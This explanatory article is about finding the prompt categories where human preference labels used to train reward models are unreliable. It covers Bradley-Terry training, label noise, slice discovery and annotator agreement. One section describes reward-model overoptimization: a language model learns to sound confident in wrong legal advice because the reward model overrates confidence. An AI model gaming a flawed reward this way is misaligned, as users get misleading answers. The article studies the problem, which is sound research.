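# Finding the prompt categories where human preference labels for reward models are least reliable

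## How preference labels train a reward model, and why an average hides weak categories

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a single score for how good people would find it. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. They then train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing video clips a second or two long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

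Label quality can differ a good deal between prompt categories, which are groups of prompts that share a describable property such as topic, task, language, difficulty or risk. For example, an annotator who can see at once which of two birthday poems is nicer may be unable to tell which of two tax answers is right. Label quality certainly differs between individual pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that agreement between annotators ranged from about 65% for the least proficient people on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Random choice would give 50%. Someone auditing a preference dataset needs to know which categories have poor labels and whether the reward model does worse on them. Reward models are usually described by their accuracy over all held-out pairs, but that average doesn't show either of these things.

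### From one prompt to one update

In an invented example, a user asks whether a tenant may stop paying rent while the boiler is broken. Response A explains that the answer depends on local law and lists the steps to take first. Response B confidently answers yes in two sentences.

For InstructGPT, most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors did the labelling. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. For each pair, the reward model receives one bit, which records which response ranked higher. It doesn't record how sure the annotator was or, on a legal question, whether they looked up the law. Some interfaces collect more. In *Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert, who writes an online textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point preference scale, but the developers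 still reduced the answer to a binary choice for training.

The reward model now scores both responses, say r_A = 1.5 and r_B = −0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the two scores into a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the model scores response A 2 points above response B, it gives A a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.13, and the update pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.88. So if A is the better response, the wrong label pushes the scores about seven times as strongly as the right label would. *Unbiased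 Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks most firmly against their label, and that mislabelled pairs are often among them.

### What the formula assumes about disagreement

Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted disagreement between annotators depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores predict a 50:50 split, a gap of 0.4 predicts 60:40, and a gap of 2 predicts 88:12. The scores are also the same for every annotator, following the common assumption, set out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), that a single unobservable reward function generates all the labels. If two annotators disagree about the tenancy answers, their labels therefore count as noisy readings of the same scale, even if the annotators want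 different things from an answer. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects that real preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular, and that the score reduces tone, honesty, length and taste to one number.

Christiano and colleagues had already found that the plain formula underestimated how often annotators make mistakes, even on easy comparisons. They therefore assumed that, for every pair, the annotator has the same 10% chance of answering at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the reward gap.

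*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a more general version, which divides the gap by a noise scale. The larger the scale, the less a real difference in quality affects the labels. An ordinary reward model has no separate noise scale for legal questions and for poems. A 60:40 split on the tenancy pair trains it the same way whether the two answers are nearly equal or A is far better and many annotators cannot see it. Nobody can tell afterwards from the scores which was the case.

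### The averaging problem

Suppose legal questions make up 4% of a test set, and on those the reward model picks the labelled response 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin. On the remaining 96% it is right 90% of the time. All numbers here are invented. The overall accuracy is

0.04 × 55% + 0.96 × 90% = 88.6%

If a team repairs the legal category and raises its accuracy to 75%, overall accuracy rises to 89.4%, a gain of 0.8 points. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 1 point, so this gain would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Raising accuracy on everything else from 90% to 91% would add more, 0.96 points. A team choosing between these two improved models by overall accuracy would therefore keep the one that is still close to useless on legal questions.

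Small prompt categories are common in preference data. Of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation, 2.6% for answers from a supplied text and 1.9% for extraction of information. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied the training labels with 72.4% accuracy, and those of annotators left out of training with 69.6%. The first figure nearly equals the 72.6% rate at which the annotators agreed with one another, but an average this high could still hide a weak category. If accuracy on the extraction prompts were 55%, it would lower the average by only about a third of a percentage point.

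### From a weak category to bad behaviour

Developers use the reward model's scores as a target, so scoring errors in a weak category can affect which responses the language model gives. In InstructGPT's last stage, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Best-of-n sampling, which skips this training, generates n responses and keeps the one with the top score. Both methods select for high scores, so they favour a response that the reward model overrates as much as one that deserves the same score.

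Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when outputs are optimized against a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the smaller ones. Quality, as scored by the large model, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d measures how far the output has moved from the original model and a and b are fitted constants, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and declines beyond that point.

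Part of the mechanism can be worked out for a single category. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the fraction of any gain in score that reflects better quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the quality and noise variances. If the noise variance is a ninth of the quality variance, 90% of the gain is real. If the two are equal, half is. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller but never lowers true quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they saw needs some other explanation. A systematic error would explain it. If annotators tend to reward confident answers to legal questions, the reward model learns to score confidence, and the language model learns to sound confident even when its advice is wrong, such as when it tells tenants to stop paying rent.

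How far a model can safely be optimized against a reward model depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting model, so K should grow only about as fast as log M. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, whose logarithm is 12.6. A category with 4% of them would have 12,000, whose logarithm is 9.4, so a drift limit suited to the whole dataset would be about a third too generous for that category. Applying the rule to individual categories is an extrapolation, but it fits how the penalty works, since one setting governs every prompt and isn't tightened where labels are few. Both sets of experiments used a model in place of human annotators, so they are good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence for its size when human errors cluster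 by topic. On the size of the effect, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could cut the trained model's win rate by 30%.

A category can also be rare in the labelled pairs that train the reward model but common in the prompts later used to train the language model. InstructGPT's reward-model data, for example, included prompts written by the annotators, while its reinforcement-learning prompts came only from customers and had no human labels.

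### Hidden stratification and the four causes

In medical imaging, this problem is called "hidden stratification". Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases, on which a model may fail even though its overall performance looks fine. They expected models to do worse on subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart by eye, and on those where a misleading cue accompanies the diagnosis.

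Their starkest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which is similar to accuracy on preference pairs. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The drain is the treatment, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

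A model can do poorly on a common category and well on a rare one. In a set of bone and joint x-rays labelled normal or abnormal, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, yet only 60% of those cases had originally been labelled abnormal, and AUC for the category was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases but had an AUC of 0.98, because it is easy to see on an x-ray. An audit of only the small categories would have missed the problem with joint disease.

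The problem persists in medicine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a model that had an accuracy of 0.89 for men with high body-mass index but detected about one in ten of the positive cases in that subgroup. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the field's recurring failures.

Preference data need a somewhat different list of causes of unreliable labels, because two responses can be good in different ways, whereas an x-ray either shows a fracture or does not. Four causes are worth separating because each affects the scores differently and more labelling helps with only some of them.

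| Cause | What is wrong in the category | What the reward model learns | What more labels of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | Too few pairs to fix a pattern | A score gap that depends partly on luck | Cure it |
| Label errors | Labels the same annotator would withdraw after reading carefully and checking the facts | Usually the right order, with too small a gap | Steady the order, leave the gap too small |
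| Ambiguous pairs | Careful, informed people still prefer different responses | A small gap, correctly | Measure the split better without removing it |
| Shared errors | Most annotators make the same mistake in the same direction | The wrong order, firmly | Entrench it |

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models of every size stayed close to chance. That threshold applies to a whole dataset. A reward model can apply what it learns from similar categories to a rare one, so 2,000 is not a minimum for each category. But this helps less when a category has different rules for which response is better.

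The row on label errors follows from a result that Wang and colleagues derive. If one response is better and annotators record the wrong one with probability η, the best-fitting score gap is log((1 − η)/η). The gap is 2.9 at 5% errors, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%, and above 50% the order reverses. With enough data, error rates below 50% therefore shrink the gap without reversing the order, but with little data they can also reverse it.

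Errors that annotators share are hard for an auditor to detect. Agreement between annotators stays high, and so does the reward model's accuracy, because the held-out pairs are usually labelled by the same annotators, who make the same mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who labelled its training data, since training can reward the model for exploiting quirks in their labelling. The 55% in the invented example would be visible once someone looked at legal questions separately, but if the annotators shared a preference for confident answers, the figure might be 90% despite the errors.

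### Noise that depends on the prompt

Much of the work on robust training assumes one error rate for the whole dataset, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10%. The alternative is noise that depends on the prompt and its responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write it as ρ(x), the probability that the recorded label for input x differs from the true one. Xu and colleagues give every pair its own flip probability ε. If p is the probability of the recorded label without flipping, then with flipping it is

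(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and they estimate ε from the length of the responses, from how improbable a language model finds the text, and from the size of the score gap. Their argument for doing so is hard to dispute: there is no good reason why the chance of a mistake should be independent of what the annotator is reading.

If 10% of all labels are wrong, the error rate could be 10% in every category. It could also be 8% in most of the data and 58% in a category that holds 4% of it, so that most labels in that category are wrong. Wang and colleagues offer a corrected loss that needs only a guess at the overall error rate, and they prove that it still works where the true rate is lower than the guess. The guess has to be below 50%, so the proof doesn't cover the category at 58%.

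Both ways of writing the noise assume that each pair has a true label. An ambiguous pair may not have one, and then ρ(x) has no clear meaning. This is one reason to separate ambiguity from error before estimating any noise rate.

### Where human labels are still in use

Developers now use two substitutes alongside human preference labels. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or an instruction to write in lowercase, they can reward correctness directly or build the preference pair automatically. The other substitute is AI feedback, in which another model chooses the better response. People remain the obvious judges when there is no correct answer, such as in Lambert's examples of which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If checkable prompts move to automatic rewards, a larger share of the remaining human labels will be for the kinds of prompt on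 which disagreement is most likely.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the leading laboratories' latest models is not publicly known. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the collection methods. The largest recent human datasets are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Evidence about weak categories therefore comes mostly from open datasets, which vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five of them. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human and AI labels, and 47.77% in SHP, a human-labelled dataset. The flags mark only suspected errors, and many of those in SHP are probably close calls. Even so, an error rate from one of these datasets can't be assumed to hold for another.

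## Dividing the data into prompt categories

An auditor has to measure label quality separately for each prompt category, but most preference datasets don't come with usable categories. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports that open preference datasets mostly lack detailed annotations of individual pairs.

An auditor can fix the categories in advance, for example by task or language, and assign every prompt to one. Alternatively, an algorithm can search the data for groups of pairs on which something goes wrong, and the auditor then works out what those pairs have in common. Fixed categories are easy to explain and compare across datasets, but they miss any weakness that nobody thought to look for. Discovered categories can reveal unexpected weaknesses, but they may be hard to name, and they miss whatever the algorithm's numerical representation of the text leaves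 out.

### Categories fixed in advance

| Property | How to assign it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as coding or editing | A person or language model picks from a list | One prompt can ask for several tasks |
| Topic, such as law or cooking | As for task | Topics nest, and no list is complete |
| Language | A language-identification program | Some prompts mix languages |
| Length of conversation | Count the turns or words | The cut-offs are arbitrary |
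| Difficulty | A rating by an expert or language model | A question can be hard to answer but its answers easy to judge, or the reverse |
| Risk | A person or model applies a harm policy | The category changes with the policy |

Djuhera and colleagues ran a tool called Magpie on five datasets built for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Magpie has a language model give each prompt one of 12 task labels and rate its difficulty, quality and safety. In the four general-purpose datasets, 37–51% of prompts were requests for information. Editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6%.

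They also scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In the four general-purpose datasets, it agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often on the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. This suggests label quality differs by task, but the evidence is weak because the code pairs came from a different source, some of the labels came from GPT-4 instead of people, and a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

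*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorts preference data into seven categories of human values, including information seeking, civility and tolerance, and justice and rights. The categories came from a review of philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers hand-coded 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. After several rounds of discussion, all five coded the same 200 texts independently and reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the hand-coded texts and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. It assigned 1.76% of HH-RLHF to justice and rights, but only 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. That is about 8 of 19,578 texts, far too few to measure label quality.

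The classifier did worst on empathy and well-being, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.65. (F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a category that belong there with the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds.) Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rarity of those values, but justice and rights was even rarer and had the highest score, 0.88. A more likely reason seems to be that empathy and well-being have less distinctive wording.

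Misclassified prompts make a category with unreliable labels look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40% of the labels in a category are wrong, compared with 10% elsewhere, and only 65% of the pairs assigned to the category belong there. The auditor will then measure an error rate of 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 10% = 29.5%.

### Properties of the prompt and of the response pair

In HH-RLHF, the values had almost the same shares among chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge, for example, accounted for 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones. This is probably because both texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). So although Obi and colleagues set out to audit preferences, their categories mostly describe prompts.

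Topic, language and risk are properties of the prompt, so an auditor can know them before anyone has written a response. Other properties belong to the response pair, such as a difference in length or formatting, or whether only one of the responses is a refusal. A developer trying to fix unreliable labels can send all legal prompts to lawyers, but someone has to identify the pairs where the more confident answer is wrong before those can be sent to anyone.

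How hard a pair is to label depends on both the prompt and the responses. If one answer to a tenancy question is sound and the other is gibberish, anyone can label the pair, but if both are fluent and differ on a point of law, few people can. Labels in a category can therefore be reliable for one generation of models and unreliable for the next, even if the prompts stay the same.

An auditor can combine the two by fixing the prompt categories and then searching for response properties within each. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding superficial cues that predict a label, does this with the subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The strongest cue in the safety subset was an apologetic refusal, which changed the odds of a response being preferred by a factor of 161. The strongest cue was markdown headers in the factuality subset and a teacherly opening in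 the mathematics subset. Searching the pooled data could have obscured these differences. But a cue doesn't prove that the labels are bad, since refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) deals only with responses. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, its method produced six properties that the model may reward without good reason, including redundant elaboration and prestigious wording. A list like this helps correct the reward model, but it doesn't identify which prompts need new labels.

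### Searching for weak groups

Researchers call the search for weak groups slice discovery. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define it as follows. Take a trained model and its loss ℓ on each example. A group S is an error slice if

E[ℓ | example in S] > E[ℓ] + ε

where ε is a margin chosen in advance, and if S is also as coherent as possible. For a reward model, ℓ can be 1 when the model ranks a pair against its label and 0 otherwise. In the invented example from the previous section, the overall error was 11.4% and the error on legal questions was 45%, so with a margin of 10 points legal questions are an error slice. The requirement of coherence is essential. Without it, the collection of all misranked pairs would qualify, with an error of 100%, and would tell the auditor nothing. The search also needs held-out pairs, because a large model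 can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the wrong labels.

This definition treats the labels as correct. A high loss can mean that the reward model is poor or that the labels are inconsistent, and the search doesn't distinguish the two. If each pair has several labels, an auditor can replace ℓ with the disagreement between annotators, which measures the labels' consistency directly. Neither version of the search finds errors that most annotators share.

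Yu and colleagues' own algorithm, MCSD, groups examples in four steps:

1. A pretrained model turns each example i into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for examples with similar content. The auditor also records the loss l_i of the model under test.
2. The algorithm links each example to its k nearest neighbours, setting q_ij = 1 if j is among the neighbours of i and 0 otherwise.
3. A solver gives every example a weight w_i between 0 and 1 so as to maximize Σ w_i l_i + λ Σ w_i w_j q_ij, with the sum of the weights capped at αn, where n is the number of examples and α is the share of the data the slice may take up.
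4. The αn examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another, the auditor removes them and runs the search again.

The constant λ sets the weight of coherence relative to error. Suppose the slice can hold 50 pairs. Fifty misranked pairs scattered across unrelated subjects have a total loss of 50 and no links, so they score 50. Fifty legal pairs, of which the model misranks 30, might have 250 links and score 30 + 250λ. The legal group scores higher when λ exceeds 0.08.

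MCSD returns a group of the chosen size even when the data contain no weak category, because the margin ε appears in the definition but not in the quantity the solver maximizes. An auditor therefore has to check the margin afterwards, on pairs the search didn't use.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, a benchmark of 886 image-classification settings with known weak groups. On average, 61% of the ten top-ranked images belonged to the weak group, both when the group was rare and when its labels were noisy. The next best method, Domino, reached 52% in both cases. On CivilComments, a text dataset, they examined a classifier that recognized 61.2% of toxic comments overall and found a slice in which it recognized only 25.2%. Most of the comments in that slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups. These results are encouraging for rare and noisy groups, but none of the tests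 used preference data, where the difference between two responses matters as well as the content of one text.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) add a person to the search in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. The auditor starts with a few examples labeled as inside or outside a suspected slice, and trains a small classifier on embeddings to predict membership. The algorithm picks the example the classifier is least confident about, a person labels it, and the classifier retrains with the new label. This repeats until the labeling budget runs out.

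They tried this on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, again with no preference data. A few hundred answers were enough to recognize comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder to recognize, and a simple linear classifier's accuracy on them improved little before 1,000 answers. A small neural network did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available answers, but it needed careful tuning.

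Accuracy can overstate how well a method works here, because a classifier that always answers "no" is 96% accurate for a category that holds 4% of the data. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, so active learning looks most useful for collecting more examples of a weakness the auditor already suspects. Going by the Jigsaw results, it should work better for "mentions a tenancy" than for "the confident answer is misleading", because only the first category has typical words.

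### Discovering what annotators reward

Two methods designed for preference data describe in plain language which responses the annotators favoured. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to compress a dataset into a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm clusters similar principles and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the algorithm ranks them by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

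To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 response pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. When one response emphasized neutrality over information more than the other did, annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial topics, chose it 58% of the time. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two AI models' answers, chose it 41% of the time.

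By default, the full algorithm discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data, which is a problem when auditing rare categories. For example, it would drop a principle that applied only to legal questions if those made up 4% of the data. The bias experiment stopped before this filtering step. Findeis and colleagues also stress that a principle can match the labels without being the annotators' reason for them, and that several different lists of principles may fit equally well.

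*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts from the responses instead. It analyses seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Its method, WIMHF, has three steps.

In the first step, an embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract the numbers for response B from those for response A. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild each difference from a list of features, most of which must be zero. Because only a few features can be active (nonzero) at once, each tends to represent one recognizable concept. WIMHF uses 32 features, of which 4 are active for an average pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the concept and negative when B does.

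This step doesn't use the labels, so the features show what a dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content. Better annotators won't help if no pair of responses in a category differs on the point that matters.

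The second step describes each feature in words. A language model reads five pairs on which the feature is strong and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses. Another model, given only the description, marks which response in each of 300 held-out pairs fits it better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps only descriptions whose correlation is statistically significant after a correction for the number of features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 pass. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description that passes can still match its feature only loosely. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat the descriptions as starting points and to read the pairs themselves.

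The third step relates each feature to the labels by logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·d)

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in word count and α is a constant. Many annotators favour long answers, so including d keeps a feature from seeming important only because it correlates with length. The coefficient β measures how strongly annotators favoured the feature when two answers were equally long, and Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate.

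To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues predicted labels from the features alone and compared the result with a fine-tuned reward model. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. But they achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF, so an auditor who used them on HH-RLHF would miss most of what determines the labels.

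Some evidence suggests that the features reflect annotators' reasons. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 top features (ten per dataset) significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

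### Conflicting preferences and the relabelling experiment

The preference against refusals was the largest effect in LMArena. Responses that refused the user's request had a win rate 31 points lower at equal length. But in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. A developer who pools the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory labels for the same kind of prompt.

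HH-RLHF annotators also disliked deflection in general, and answers that expressed uncertainty instead of responding directly lost 14 points as well. They wanted direct answers to most questions and refusals of dangerous ones, so whether they rewarded an evasive reply depended on the prompt. The prompt also mattered in Community Alignment, where answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that the prompts were unrelated to sustainability, such as requests for formal outfits or help building a website. The annotators were probably right to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even on prompts where it is relevant.

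Movva and colleagues then tested whether they could repair the LMArena labels. They ranked the pairs by the feature that is strongest when one response refuses and the other gives unsafe content, then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs. They trained one reward model on the original labels and others on the altered ones, all starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench 2. With 1,000 swaps, accuracy on the safety subset rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random choice would score 25%). Accuracy on the other subsets, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

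The two LMArena releases that Movva and colleagues used held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels had a large influence on one category. That supports repairing labels by category instead of cleaning the whole dataset. However, the repaired model still gets more than half of the safety items wrong, and annotators did not judge the 1,000 pairs again. The visitors who voted for unsafe answers may well have preferred them. If so, their votes are not label errors, and swapping them imposes a safety policy that the voters didn't share. Discovery gave a reason to look for a problem with refusals. Once someone suspects that problem, a fixed category would find these pairs too, since a language model that Movva and colleagues used as a judge found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of the dataset.

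WIMHF has two serious limits for someone auditing prompt categories. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. They also removed non-English prompts. Their results therefore don't cover two kinds of category that an auditor would want to check early: factual questions that annotators can't verify and languages with few annotators.

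The other limit is that the features describe the responses and capture the prompt only indirectly, through what the responses reveal about it. Adding the prompt to the embeddings improved the average AUC by less than 0.01. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the prompt and response interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, so the prompt seems to matter most on the dataset that the features explain worst. An auditor can work around this limit by running the regression separately in each fixed prompt category and looking for features whose effect changes size or sign. Movva and colleagues suggest learning weights that depend on the prompt, but leave this to future work.

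### When the categories don't work

A category can be too broad. About half of the prompts in two of Djuhera and colleagues' datasets fall under information seeking, which could include both recipes and tax law. Suppose this category holds half of all pairs and includes every legal question. If legal questions make up 4% of all pairs, they make up 8% of the category. With the accuracies from the earlier example, 55% on legal questions and 90% on the rest, accuracy in the category is 87.2%, so the low accuracy on legal questions is still hidden.

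Splitting the data further soon produces too many categories. Twelve tasks, five levels of difficulty and five levels of prompt quality make 300 combinations. A dataset of 20,000 pairs averages about 67 pairs per combination, and the rare combinations have far fewer, so some will seem to have unreliable labels by chance unless the auditor allows for small samples and multiple comparisons.

Discovery methods can also return more groups than anyone has time to read. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ranks groups by how compact they are and how consistently the model makes the same wrong prediction in them. It multiplies each group's score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the size of the group and τ is a constant, so that tiny groups rank lower. With τ = 100, a group of 20 keeps only 18% of its score. This moves noise down the list, but also rare categories, which may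 be the ones the auditor is looking for. The consistency measure also doesn't work for preference pairs, because if the order of the two responses is random, the wrong prediction will be "A" about half the time in any group.

Finally, a group may be impossible to describe to an annotator. When Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT what set their group of toxic comments apart, it listed detailed historical and ethical discussion, criticism of conservatism and defence of marginalized groups. An annotator would struggle to apply that to a new comment. Konforti and colleagues warn that an explanation from a separate language model may not reflect why the model under test fails. A developer can test a description by giving it to two people who haven't seen the group and asking them to sort the same new prompts. If they sort them differently, the developer can't write guidelines for the category or route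 its prompts to experts, even if its measured error rate is accurate.

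## Measuring how consistent the labels are in each category

Once the pairs are in categories, an auditor can measure label consistency in two ways. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same pair. Repeat consistency is how often one annotator gives the same label when shown the same or an equivalent item again. Most published figures are for agreement, and interpreting them takes some care.

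### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose three annotators label the pair of tenancy answers and two of them choose A. There are three ways to pick two of the annotators, and in only one of them do both annotators agree, so raw agreement on this pair is 1/3. If a out of n annotators choose A, raw agreement is

[a(a − 1) + (n − a)(n − a − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

A category's agreement is the average agreement over its pairs. Agreement can't be computed for a pair with only one label, so if a dataset has one label per pair, the auditor first has to collect second labels for a sample of pairs.

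Annotators who label at random still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators choose the first response with frequencies q₁ and q₂, then p_e = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). When the software shows the responses in random order, each annotator should choose the first one about half the time, so p_e is about 0.5 and kappa is about 2p_o − 1.

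The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 65% to 85% range in OpenAI's summarization work corresponds to kappas of 0.3 to 0.7. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) provides a check on the shortcut. People in that study judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and their agreement was 56.0%. The shortcut converts this to a kappa of 0.12, and the paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, of 0.118.

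A mild habit of choosing the first response barely changes kappa. If both annotators choose it 60% of the time, p_e rises to 0.52, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48 instead of 0.50. The shortcut can be far too high when almost all the labels are the same, which can easily happen when annotators judge single items instead of comparing two. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 400 requests was answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. Raw agreement was 97.75% and chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010, while the shortcut would have given 0.955.

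Kappa can be misleading when comparing categories. If annotators mark prompts as harmful or harmless, a category in which nearly every prompt is harmless can have high agreement and a kappa near zero, even though the annotators are as careful as in other categories. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem if the order of the responses is random.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. For Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators chose from six options between −3 (response 1 is much better) and 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. Ordinary kappa counts any two different options as a disagreement. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts the squared distance between them:

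κ_w = 1 − (mean squared distance between two labels for the same pair) / (mean squared distance expected by chance)

Weighting disagreements by their squared distance on the scale makes sense for strength of preference, but it can hide the disagreements that matter most to a reward model. The scikit-learn function that Wang and colleagues cite measures distance as the number of steps between options. "Response 1 is slightly better" and "response 2 is slightly better" are one step apart, so a disagreement between them gets a weight of 1. "Slightly better" and "much better" for the same response are two steps apart, so that disagreement gets a weight of 4. Only the first disagreement reverses the training label, even though it gets the smaller weight. An auditor should therefore also report plain agreement on which response is better.

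Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average distance between labels for the same item and D_e is the average distance between labels picked at random from the whole dataset. The auditor chooses how to measure distance. For simple choices, it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ, and for ratings on a scale, it is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each of them labelled only some of the items.

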